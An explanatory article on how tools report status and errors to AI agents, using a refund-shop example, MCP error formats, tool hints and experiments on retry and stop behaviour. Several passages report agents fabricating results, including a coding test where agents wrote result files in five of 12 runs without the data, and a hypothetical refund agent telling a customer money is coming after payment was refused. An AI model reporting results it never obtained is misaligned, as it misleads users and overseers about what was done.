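# How tools report status and confidence to AI agents, and how agents retry, re-plan and verify

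## What an agent, a tool and a status signal are

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text; it cannot look up an order, send a payment or delete a file. A tool is software that does such things on request, such as a database query, a web search or a payment service. Each call to a tool returns a result, which includes a status signal that shows whether the call worked and, if not, why. Some tools add a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the result is to be right. The agent uses these results to choose its next action, so a misleading result can lead a capable model to take a wrong step even when its reasoning is sound.

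### The agent loop

The model only requests tool calls, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs them. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer states which operations exist and what shape their inputs and outputs take, and the model decides when to call them. In each round, the model writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the code, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes either another request or a final answer. On Anthropic's interface, the harness repeats this for as long as the model's reply carries the stop reason "tool_use". Any other stop reason ends the loop, even if the job is unfinished because the model hit its length limit or refused.

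*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the data that one such round produces in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The request is a record with the tool's name (`shell`), its arguments (a command that prints the file README.md) and an identifier. The result is another record with the same identifier and a string of text. Codex appends both to the conversation, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A wrong result therefore stays in the prompt at least until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

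Because a tool's result arrives as text, the model has to interpret it. In an ordinary program, an error code sends execution down a branch that a programmer wrote for it. OpenAI's *Function calling* tells developers that the result should typically be a string in any format they like (JSON, error codes, plain text), which the model will interpret "as needed". No rule forces the model to treat the word "error" as an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed documentation and source code and found no inference engine or model gateway that rewrites or annotates failed tool results. The harness, however, can act before the model sees a failure. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, turns a crash inside a tool into a message to the model, and the LangChain framework offers a component that retries the tool.

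Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a short session in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and sees them pass, then reports that it has fixed the bug. The first tool call succeeded even though the tests failed, because the test command ran and reported the failures. A poorly designed status signal can make this result look the same as a command that could not run.

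These words do not have settled meanings. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness, which executes, from the scaffold, which holds the instructions and tool descriptions. It also notes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model.

### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that order 1042, which cost $80, arrived broken, and the shop's rules allow a full refund. The agent has to refund the $80 exactly once. It has three tools: `get_order` reads an order's record, `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer, and `list_refunds` lists the refunds already made on an order. If nothing goes wrong, the run takes four steps.

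1. The model requests `get_order` for order 1042. The result gives a total of $80.00 and the status "delivered".
2. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 1042 and $80.00. The result gives a refund number and the status "succeeded".
3. The model requests `list_refunds` for order 1042. The result holds one entry, for $80.00.
4. The model writes to the customer that the refund is on its way.

Only one of the three tools, `issue_refund`, has a side effect, which is a lasting change that a call makes in the world. The other two are idempotent, meaning that calling them several times has the same effect as calling them once. Calling `issue_refund` twice for an $80 refund can send $160, unless its developer made it idempotent.

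Order 1042 must end up with exactly one refund, for $80. This is a postcondition, a statement of what must be true afterwards if a call did its job. The call to `list_refunds` in step 3 is a read-back, a second call that reads the affected state to check whether the postcondition holds. The message in step 4 is not evidence of whether it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for testing. An agent may tell a user that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

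### How a call can fail

A failure is loud if the tool reports it as an error. It is silent if the call returns a well-formed result whose content is wrong, stale or incomplete, with no error. Separately from this, a failure is transient if the same call may succeed later, and permanent if repeating the same call cannot cure it. *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark that breaks tools on purpose, crosses the two distinctions (with "explicit" and "implicit" for loud and silent) and tests agents on all four combinations. In the refund shop they could look like this:

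| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | `issue_refund` returns "503 Service Unavailable" during a short outage | `issue_refund` returns an error because the order is too old for a refund |
| Silent | `list_refunds` reads a copy of the database that lags by some seconds, and returns an empty list | `get_order` returns the list price of $100, although the customer paid $80 |

An agent can sometimes recover from a permanent error by changing its call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests agents with four faults: a timeout, a tool that vanishes from the list, a renamed parameter, and a returned value that is corrupted but keeps its shape. When a parameter has been renamed, repeating the call with the old name will never work, but a call with the new name will. Only the corrupted value produces no explicit error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from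 Silent API Failures* (2026) likewise counts errors, timeouts and malformed data as visible failures. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) instead applies the word "silent" to the agent, when it confidently asserts a result that it never obtained.

Every step of the refund run can go wrong. In step 1, the model may pass the wrong order number and get back a record that looks fine because it correctly describes someone else's order. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the application already knows. If the application knows the order, code can supply the number, and the refund function needs no order argument.

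The hardest case is a timeout on `issue_refund` in step 2, when the harness waits and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid and only the reply was lost. The model reads the same message in both cases, so it can't tell from the message which happened. If it repeats the call, the customer ends up with $80 in the first case and $160 in the second. If it moves on, the customer ends up with nothing in the first case and $80 in the second. Step 2 can also fail silently, if "succeeded" only means that the service has queued a payment and the bank rejects it a day later.

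The read-back in step 3 can mislead too. If `list_refunds` lags, it returns an empty list just after a successful refund, and an agent that relies on the list issues a second refund. A check is any procedure, in code or by a model, that accepts or rejects a call or its result. A false pass is a wrong result that a check accepts. If the model entered $8 instead of $80, a check that only looks for a refund on the order will give a false pass. The shop can also put checks outside the agent's reasoning, between the agent and the payment service. A set of such checks is a verification layer. For example, a few lines of code could block any refund that would take the total refunded on an order above the price paid. That check would stop the second $80 refund even if the model had misread everything before it, but it would allow the $8 refund.

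When a tool has to guess, it can return a confidence score with its answer. If the customer had given no order number, a matching tool might have returned order 1042 with a score of 0.8. The scores have good calibration if, for example, matches scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. They have good discrimination if right matches score higher than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

### Where the loop came from

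The problem is older than language models. Around 1970 the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room, following plans made by a program named STRIPS. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, an early paper on this line of work, stated that a robot must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding when its software cannot fully model its surroundings. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a program called PLANEX that did this monitoring. For every point in a plan, PLANEX worked out a "kernel", the smallest set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. The last kernel is the goal itself. Each earlier kernel consists of what the next action needs, plus whatever the following kernel needs that this action does not supply. Before every step, PLANEX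 searched backwards from the goal for a kernel that held in the robot's current model of the world. If the goal held, it stopped; if an earlier kernel held, it ran the action that came next; if none held, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

Skipping, repeating and re-planning all follow from that one rule, as Fikes shows in an anticipated run. The robot has to bring three boxes together using a map that misplaces one box, omits another and marks a closed door as open. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the unmapped one, photographs it and adds it to the model. PLANEX repeats the action, and this time the robot finds a way round, discovers that the first box is elsewhere and corrects the map. The corrected map shows that this box is already where the plan would have put it, so PLANEX skips the push. At the closed door no kernel holds, and STRIPS plans a route through two other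 doors. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, also let PLANEX repeat actions with different arguments, so that if a door was locked the robot could go through another room without a new plan. They say that many of these troubles would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but that this would take too much computation. An agent built on a language model comes close to doing this, since the model chooses afresh after each result.

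PLANEX judged an action by testing statements about the world, whereas behaviour trees rely on a status that the action returns. Game developers devised behaviour trees to control characters, and roboticists later adopted them. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), a node returns Success if it has achieved its goal, Running while it is under way, and Failure otherwise. Parent nodes combine these values. A Sequence node runs its children in order and succeeds only if all of them succeed. A Fallback node tries its children one after another and fails only if all of them fail. In an example from *Flexible Behavior Trees* (2022), a Fallback node fails only once both "Eat Sandwich" and "Eat Apple" have failed. The designer thus writes the alternative plan in advance. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) defines Success for an action as correct completion, but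 the parent node receives only the returned value. If a leaf wrongly returns Success, every node above it relies on a false status.

Language models entered this tradition as planners. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), a pretrained model chooses from a robot's library of short skills, each with a brief description in words, and gets text feedback about whether the last skill succeeded, which objects are in view, and any comments from a person. *ReAct* (2022) added language to the model's set of actions, so that the model could write down a thought between tool calls and read what each tool returned. How much the thoughts helped is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the gains on household tasks in a text world to the close similarity between the task and the worked examples in the prompt, and found that small changes to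 the examples undermined those gains. This criticism applies to the prompting method, not to the loop of calls and observations.

### Five responses to a result

After a tool call, an agent can do one of five things. It can proceed, accepting the result and moving to the next step. It can retry, making the same call with the same arguments. It can revise the call by changing the arguments, for instance when `issue_refund` rejects "eighty dollars" because it requires a number. It can re-plan, choosing another tool or sequence of steps. After the timeout, for example, the refund agent can check `list_refunds` before deciding what to do about the payment. Or it can escalate, stopping and handing the decision to a person.

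Agents already mix these responses without anyone scripting the choice. Anthropic notes that when permission rules block a call, Claude gets the rejection as a tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not continue. Escalation is the newest response on the list. Fikes's published algorithm for PLANEX can return success, run an action or call for a new plan, but it has no branch that asks a person. The refund agent needs one because if `issue_refund` times out and `list_refunds` is also down, none of its tools can establish whether the money moved, and someone at the shop will have to check the payment account.

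## What a tool reports after a call

Whether an agent should repeat a call, revise it, re-plan or escalate depends on facts about the failure, and often only the tool has those facts. Suppose `get_order` returns the list price of $100 for order 1042, although the customer paid $80. The model requests a refund of $100, and the payment service refuses it. The tool could report this in one line:

```
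Error: refund could not be processed
```

The model now has no reason to prefer waiting, changing the amount or handing the case to a person, and repeating the same call looks as sensible as anything else. A better report passes on what the tool had in hand when it refused:

```
{
  "ok": false,
  "error_class": "invalid_argument",
  "cause": "amount_exceeds_amount_paid",
  "argument": "amount",
  "maximum": 80.00,
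  "repeat_unchanged": "never",
  "money_moved": false,
  "evidence": {
    "amount_paid": 80.00,
    "refunds_on_order": [],
    "read_at": "14:02:10"
  }
}
```

### What each field is for

The success flag, `ok`, shows that the call failed, so the model should not proceed. The error class narrows down what to do instead. The model should revise the call if an argument was invalid, get new credentials if the login expired, and wait if there is an outage. The cause narrows this further, since a refund in the wrong currency would also be an invalid argument but would need a different correction. The `argument` field shows that the amount was wrong, so the model has no reason to change the order number, which was right.

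The agent can use the `maximum` field to correct its request, but the field gives the highest amount the service will accept, which may not be the amount the shop owes. Here the two amounts are the same because the shop's rules allow a full refund. If the shop owed the customer only $20 for a scratched lid, an agent that always corrected to the maximum would overpay by $60.

Two fields help the agent decide whether to repeat the call. `repeat_unchanged` marks the failure as permanent; for a short outage it could hold a waiting time instead. `money_moved` is separate because a call can fail after its side effect has happened, for example if the service pays the customer and then crashes while writing its own records. The evidence shows what the tool read and when, which matters if the tool reads from a database copy that lags behind the original.

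Successful results need evidence too, since "succeeded" may only mean that a payment is queued. If the tool returns a refund number, an amount and a payment state, the agent can later read the record back and compare. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes a "Normalized Tool Contract" that adds such evidence, a confidence score and suggested next actions to every response.

A timeout doesn't fit the format above. The tool has returned nothing, so the harness has to write the report, and it can't accurately set `ok` to true or false. It should report `money_moved` as "unknown". `repeat_unchanged` should require a read-back before any retry, unless the service accepts an idempotency key, which lets it recognise a repeated request. If the format only allows true and false, the harness has to guess, and if it guesses "failed", the agent may pay twice.

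### How MCP reports a failure

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting tools to agents. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP project plans the next one for 30 March 2027. A developer wraps the refund tools in a program called a server, and the harness contains a client that lists the server's tools and calls them. Messages follow JSON-RPC, an older convention for calling functions in another program, in which every request gets either a result or an error.

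In the Model Context Protocol, a server can report a failed tool call as a protocol error or a tool execution error. A protocol error replaces the result and consists of an integer code, a short message and optional data. It covers faults in the request itself, such as the name of a tool that does not exist (code -32602). A tool execution error is formally a successful reply, in which the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the `content` field. According to the protocol's page on tools, this second kind is for failures that a model may be able to correct, including invalid input, broken business rules and failures of the service behind the tool.

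How a server reports an error affects whether the model sees it. Under the same page's rules, clients should pass tool errors to the model and may also pass on protocol errors, though the model is less likely to recover from those. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide to the official TypeScript library (SDK) for building servers and clients, goes further and describes a protocol error as something the model never sees.

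In MCP's format, a good report on the refused refund could look like this:

```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Refund refused: 100.00 is more than the 80.00
             paid on order 1042. No money has moved.
             Do not repeat this call unchanged."
  }]
}
```

The failure flag, `isError`, is the only useful part of the result that isn't English prose. The value "complete" means that the server needs no further input and has sent its final content, whether or not the refund succeeded. A client that mistook it for the success flag would count the refusal as a success. `isError` is optional, and under the Model Context Protocol's schema reference, clients treat a missing flag as false. So if a developer catches an exception and returns "refund failed" as plain text without the flag, the tool reports a success.

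`resultType` can hold "input_required" instead of "complete". A refund server could use this to ask for a supervisor's approval, and the client would then resend the call with the answer attached. This is a typed, standard way to recover from one problem, missing input.

A result can also hold `structuredContent`, which is data meant for programs to read, and the tool can publish an `outputSchema`, which formally describes that data's shape. If a tool has an `outputSchema`, the server must return data that conforms to it, and clients should check that it does. Until this year the data had to be an object with named fields, so `list_refunds` could not return a plain list. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) removed that restriction, and the schema can now describe any JSON value. Older clients may reject a plain list, so servers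 that return one must also send the same data as text.

A developer could put all eight fields of the refund report into `structuredContent`. But other shops' clients would not recognise the field names, and the TypeScript SDK skips the `outputSchema` check on any result marked `isError`. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, examined the schema of the July version and found no standard field in a completed result for an error code, a repair target, a recovery policy, a retry delay or whether the call is safe to repeat. Some projects have defined their own error formats. Mehan cites AdCP, the Ad Context Protocol, whose error object includes recovery classes and retry limits and is sent through MCP's `structuredContent`, among other routes. An issue opened in July 2026 to request a standard error object in MCP itself was still open in late August.

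The SDK can also change the report. With the TypeScript SDK, if a tool's code throws an exception, the model receives the exception's message. With the Python SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's guide *Handling errors*, the model receives the message only if the developer deliberately raised a `ToolError`. After any other crash, the model receives only a notice that the call failed, and the details go to the server's log. If the payment library crashes with "connection lost after request was sent", the TypeScript server passes that message to the model, which gives it a strong reason to look for an existing refund before issuing another. The Python server gives no such warning unless the developer foresaw the case.

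### Why invalid arguments became tool errors

Until late 2025 the standard contained conflicting guidance on bad arguments. It listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, so server developers could classify a wrong date as either. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed making every failed check of a tool's arguments a tool execution error. The proposal, SEP-1303 (a Specification Enhancement Proposal), is dated 5 August 2025 and has since reached final status.

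His example is a flight-booking tool that takes a departure date in the form dd/mm/yyyy and rejects past dates. The tool's input schema can express the date format but not the requirement that the date be in the future, so a model can follow the schema and still send an invalid date. Under the old practice, the server returned error code -32602 with the message "Invalid params". The client caught this error, so the model had no information about what was wrong and tried another past date. fredericbarthelet reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same request three times. After the change, the server returns a result marked `isError` with the text "Dates must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025", and the model can then send a date in December 2025.

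The same applies to the refused refund. A schema can require `amount` to be a positive number, but it can't limit it to what this customer paid for this order, because that depends on a record in the shop's database. The tool therefore has to send the model a message with the reason for the refusal at the time of the call.

fredericbarthelet claims that the change would significantly improve task completion, but he gives no measurements, only the behaviour of Cursor. The argument doesn't need much evidence to be convincing, since a model can't act on a message that never reaches it. How much the message helps once it does arrive is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the model and on the wording.

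An unknown tool name is still a protocol error, as is a request so malformed that its arguments are not an object. Treating an unknown name this way is odd, because a model that misspelled `issue_refund` could correct itself quite easily if it received the error. Clients are allowed to show the model the error.

### Hints that a tool declares in advance

An MCP tool can declare four facts about a call in its definition, before anyone calls it, because they do not depend on how the call turns out. The last two columns give reasonable settings for the refund shop.

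| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `list_refunds` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | true | false |
| `destructiveHint` | It may destroy or overwrite, not only add | true | not applicable | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | not applicable | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It may deal with an open set of outside parties | true | false | true |

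By default, a tool with no hints counts as one that modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026) pairs each hint with a decision that a client could base on it. A client can skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, show a warning before a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check the output of an open-world one for untrusted content. For the refund agent, the idempotency hint matters most because it would let a harness automatically repeat `list_refunds`, but not `issue_refund`, after a timeout.

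Nobody verifies the hints, so a server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag that it can't trust. As a compromise, the project requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The hints are therefore useful inside a company that runs its own servers, but little more than informational for a server downloaded from the internet. Many servers omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

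A hint can mislead even when the developer sets it honestly. A refund adds an entry to the records and deletes nothing, so a developer could justify setting `destructiveHint` to false on `issue_refund`, and a client might then drop its warning before money leaves the account. The hints also describe the tool in general, so an agent can't use them to find out what happened in a particular call. For example, `idempotentHint: false` means that a second refund could pay twice, but it doesn't show whether the first one went through. A working group on annotations plans to discuss whether tools should attach annotations to responses as well as definitions.

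### What the web's older signals offer

Web services faced the same problem long before agents did. Every HTTP response carries a three-digit status code. Codes from 400 to 499 mean that the request was at fault, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed. A response can also include a `Retry-After` header, which gives a waiting time in seconds or a date. RFC 9457, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, defines "problem details", a small JSON object for errors. Its `type` field identifies the kind of problem for software, while `title` and `detail` explain it to people. Mehan notes that, under the standard, clients should not parse `detail` to automate error handling. MCP's tool errors instead put the explanation in prose for a language model to read.

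gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs, combines a fixed vocabulary of status codes with optional prose. The list of codes that justify a retry, the maximum number of attempts and the waiting times are in a separate configuration. The reply gives the kind of failure, and the engineers who run the calling program have decided beforehand what to do about each kind.

Some services now direct these signals at agents. Since March 2026, Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, has returned structured problem details instead of a web page for its own 1xxx errors when a client asks for JSON in its `Accept` header (Cloudflare, 2026). In April it extended this to ten codes in the 500 range and added a `Retry-After` header wherever a retry makes sense (Cloudflare, 2026). The fields resemble those of the good refund report. According to Cloudflare, `error_category` classifies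 the failure, `retryable` and `retry_after` indicate whether to retry and how long to wait, and `owner_action_required` indicates whether to keep trying or escalate.

Cloudflare produces these reports only for errors it generates itself, when it cannot reach the website's own server or interpret its reply. It passes the server's own errors through unchanged. According to Cloudflare's documentation, if the site's owner has uploaded a custom error page and set no further rules, every client gets that page as HTML, whatever format it requested. An intermediary that could not interpret a server's reply also cannot determine what the server did before replying. Its advice to try again in 30 seconds is therefore sound for reading a page but risky for a refund, because the server may already have issued it.

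The tool must also pass these signals on to the agent. Suppose the payment service answers `issue_refund` with status 503 and `Retry-After: 30`. MCP has no standard field for a delay in a tool result, so the developer must write "wait 30 seconds" into the text or invent a private field. Otherwise the machine-readable delay is lost, and the agent sees only "Error: refund could not be processed".

### Mehan's audit of real failures

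Mehan wanted to know how much an ordinary program, with no language model to interpret prose, could decide from a failed MCP result alone. He describes each failure by six yes-or-no properties, which he writes as a vector (D, P, C, T, E, R):

- D, detection: software can distinguish the failure from a success.
- P, policy: it can choose a broad response, such as repairing the request, authenticating, waiting, picking an alternative or stopping.
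- C, cause: it can distinguish, say, an unknown tool from a rate limit.
- T, target: it can identify the offending argument, credential or dependency.
- E, executable repair: it can build the corrected call without guessing a value.
- R, replay: the timing, the safety of repeating the call unchanged and the state of any side effects are explicit.

The properties do not build on one another. For example, a rate-limit message may give a waiting time without a corrected request. One report is at least as good as another only if it has every property that the other has. The one-line refund error has at most one property, detection, and only if the developer set the flag. The eight-field report has all six if the client recognises the shop's field names.

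To find real failures, Mehan drew 54 repositories from MCP's public registry of servers. Fifteen advertised a remote address, and ten of those responded properly. He then provoked harmless errors by calling nonexistent tools, sending arguments of the wrong type to read-only tools, and sending well-formed but meaningless values. This produced 21 failures: ten unknown tools, seven wrong types, three invalid values and one refused login. He scored each failure twice, once using only the typed fields and once also interpreting the text.

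| Property | Typed fields only | Text interpreted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 of 21 | 21 |
| Broad policy | 8 | 19 |
| Cause | 0 | 19 |
| Target | 0 | 18 |
| Executable repair | 0 | 0 |
| Replay rules | 0 | 0 |

The three undetected failures were results whose text described an error while the typed fields indicated success. A model may notice the error by reading the text, but a harness that checks only the flag will miss it. All eight cases with a broad policy were protocol errors with code -32602, which implies that the request needs repair. Five were unknown tools and three were invalid arguments, so the code alone could not identify the cause. Those three also show that some servers still returned protocol errors for invalid arguments, a practice SEP-1303 set out to end. All ten servers ran protocol versions from 2025.

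The zeros in the middle column hardly depend on the sample. They follow from the standard, which has no fields for this information, so a larger survey would find the same unless servers used private fields. The zeros in the right-hand column are much weaker evidence. Even if the 21 failures were a random and independent sample, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% at the usual 95% level. Failures from one server tend to resemble each other, and treating the ten servers as the unit raises that bound to about 26%. The sample was also not random, because Mehan deliberately avoided rate limits, outages, timeouts and half-finished operations, which are the cases where a developer would be most likely to mention a delay or a side effect. He scored every record alone, and he makes no claim about how common any of this is across MCP servers.

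A search of the sampled source code gave a similar result. Mehan found 12 places in ten repositories where a server builds an error for production use. All 12 put the explanation in a text block, seven as plain prose and five with JSON inside the text, and none used a standard code.

He also ran a small test of whether models do better with a cause code. Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion) each chose a recovery policy five times for every failure, or 105 times per condition. Llama chose the preferred policy 42 times without the code and 39 times with it, and Qwen 6 times without it and 5 with it. When the report included the preferred policy itself, Llama chose it 95 times if it was given as JSON and 105 times if it was given as a sentence, but this mainly measures how well the model follows instructions. Both models are far smaller than those behind current agents,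 so the result is weak evidence about them. It does show that adding a field isn't enough by itself, because the model still has to work out what the code implies.

### What a schema guarantees

Schemas are the most developed part of how tools report to agents. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) isolated their effect in a controlled pilot. An agent worked on software engineering tasks in a sandbox with logs, metrics, configurations and repositories. It received the same information about its tools as free-form documentation, JSON Schema, or JSON Schema plus structured diagnostics when a call failed validation. The pilot covered all 36 combinations of these three forms, four budgets and three random seeds, using a single open model on a local machine.

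The schemas reduced interface misuse (calls that break the tool's contract) but not semantic misuse (well-formed calls that take the wrong action). The agent completed no tasks in any condition, so the pilot cannot show whether fewer malformed calls would help a more capable model finish more work. The pilot also tested only one model with three seeds. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of misuse is to be expected, because a validator compares a call with a description of permitted calls and has no access to what the user wanted.

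*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a server that checks every call to a laboratory instrument against a schema of types, units and permitted ranges, and rejects unknown fields. The paper calls this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". A setting can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for the experiment.

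In the refund shop, an input schema would reject "eighty dollars" or a negative amount, but it would accept $8 instead of $80, or order 1024 instead of 1042. Output schemas have the same limitation. If `get_order` wrongly returns $100 as the price paid, the value still passes validation against `outputSchema` because it is a positive number in the right field. The payment service caught the mistake only because it compared the requested amount with its own record of the payment.

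## How the wording and position of an error change the next step

An error reaches the model only as text, so its wording can change the model's next action. Its position in the conversation can also change that action. The harness may leave the error right after the call, restate it in the user's turn, or delete the failed call.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested wording and position separately on 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error, each with one right response. After a transient error, the model should repeat the call. After a fixable error, where the message contains the value to change, it should correct the call and try again. After an unrecoverable error, such as a refused permission, it should stop and tell the user. They wrote guidance for each kind, such as this for transient errors: "This is a temporary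 failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." Because the guidance contains the right response, the scores measure how well a model follows it, not how well the model diagnoses errors on its own.

They also wrote a "runtime note", which restates the call, its arguments and the error text in the user's turn. Combining these pieces gave five forms:

| Form | Failed call and its result | Guidance |
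|---|---|---|
| C0 | Stay in the conversation | None |
| C1 | Stay | At the end of the tool message |
| C2 | Deleted | In a runtime note at the end of the user's earlier message |
| C3 | Stay | In a runtime note in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Deleted | In a runtime note in a new user turn |

C0 is the conversation as a harness normally sends it.

### Moving the error and adding a sentence

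The first experiment tested six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as order and parcel lookups. It compared C0, C1, C2 and a version of C2 without guidance. Under C0, five of the six models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases. Moving the error to a runtime note, without guidance, led five of the six models to choose the right action more often after transient and fixable errors. Keeping the error in the tool message and adding the guidance sentence there also helped five of the six models.

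Two of the models show how uneven the effects were. The figures are the percentage of right next actions, from 60 conversations each:

| Model and error | C0 | C1 | Note, no guidance | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, transient | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixable | 2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, unrecoverable | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, transient | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
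| Llama-3.1-8B, fixable | 98 | 93 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrecoverable | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With guidance in the tool message, Qwen3-8B corrected its arguments but still almost never repeated a call that only needed repeating. It did both when the error was in a note instead. But without guidance, the note also made it call again in 40% of the cases where it should have stopped, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 70%. For these models, the note seems to encourage another call whether or not one makes sense. If `issue_refund` rejects a request because the order is too old, a note without guidance could lead to repeated, pointless retries.

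### When the right step is to stop

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem from the other five models. It almost always called again, which is right except when the error is unrecoverable. In 55 of 60 unrecoverable cases under C2, it kept calling the same tool until it reached the five-turn limit. The larger Llama-3.3-70B is better evidence against deleting the failed exchange, because it normally stops when it should. It stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors under C0, 2% under C2 and 100% under C3.

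Stronger wording did not make the 8B model stop calling tools. Even with "Do not call any tool again." in the conversation, it never stopped in 60 attempts. When a new user message followed the failed exchange, it stopped in 59 of 60. The new message was not enough by itself, since the model never stopped under C4, which includes the message but not the failed exchange. The model also stopped in 58 of 60 attempts when the history contained three failed calls in a row.

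For other models the choice between C2 and C3 matters much less. Across invented scenarios, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 points in the group of smaller models and 5.3 points in the group of larger ones, but without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the differences are -0.1 and -0.2. Woo and colleagues also injected errors at 30 places in real coding sessions, using one model from each group. With both models, the share of right actions was 34 points higher with C3 than with C0. C3 also beat C2 significantly with Qwen3.6-27B (57.8% against 45.6%), but only when responses that contained other calls besides the right one were counted as right. The difference was not significant with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The evidence that C3 works better than the usual form is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it works better than C2 comes mostly from the Llama models.

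### From the next step to the whole task

In these experiments the researchers knew what each error was. A working harness often has to infer the error type, so they built C3 into an inference engine, the program that runs the model, and added fixed rules that detect and classify errors from their text. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*, success rose by 14.2 points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with models of 32 and 70 billion. For the smaller models, most of the gain came from transient faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On permanent faults it rose from 48.3% to 51.0%, and a pass there means only that the model stopped calling tools.

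The rules supplied the right guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A client that was given the exact fault the benchmark had injected did a further 16.8 points better with the smaller models and 18.5 points better with the larger ones, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, the weaker position in the earlier experiments. The comparison changes coverage and position together, so it does not show how much each contributed, but I expect most developers would gain more from an accurate error class than from better-placed guidance.

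On the 24 multi-turn tasks of the Loud/Quiet benchmark, the same layer made no measurable difference (-1.1 and +0.5 points), and the client with perfect knowledge did no better. Loud/Quiet scores the final state of a long task, but the layer affects only a single step. The layer also gives no guidance for a missing tool, one of the benchmark's three explicit faults, because that fault is not one of the three kinds of error.

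A small test with a coding agent suggests that the layer can also keep an agent from inventing results. Two models each attempted six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With the layer on, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no result file. With it off, the agent wrote a result file in five of the 12 runs, and it must have invented the results because it never got the data. The refund agent could fail in the same way by telling the customer that the money is on its way after the service has refused to pay.

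### Whether the message contains the repair

An error message can be accurate without giving the model enough information to correct its action. In an experiment that Woo and colleagues cite, validators outside the model checked its proposed actions in 50 text games, with a limit of four model calls. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B completed 14 games with raw error messages and 36 with feedback that gave the location of the fault, the value found there and the admissible alternatives. Llama-3.1-8B went from 8 to 29. Most of the improvement came from the alternatives, since giving only the location and the value left the results near the starting point. Prose did about as well as JSON with the same content, which is reassuring because MCP tools mostly explain errors in prose.

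Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, found almost no benefit from more detailed feedback. Their system translates questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases, and asks a model to correct queries that fail. One version gave the model the database's raw error. The other made an extra model call to turn the error into specific advice, for example that `YEAR()` doesn't exist in Cypher and what to write instead. Over 1,917 corrections by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the result exactly matched the reference in 19.9% of cases with the raw error and 20.9% with the advice. Raw errors did slightly better after the team removed questions whose correct answer was an empty result, which their main metric scores too generously.

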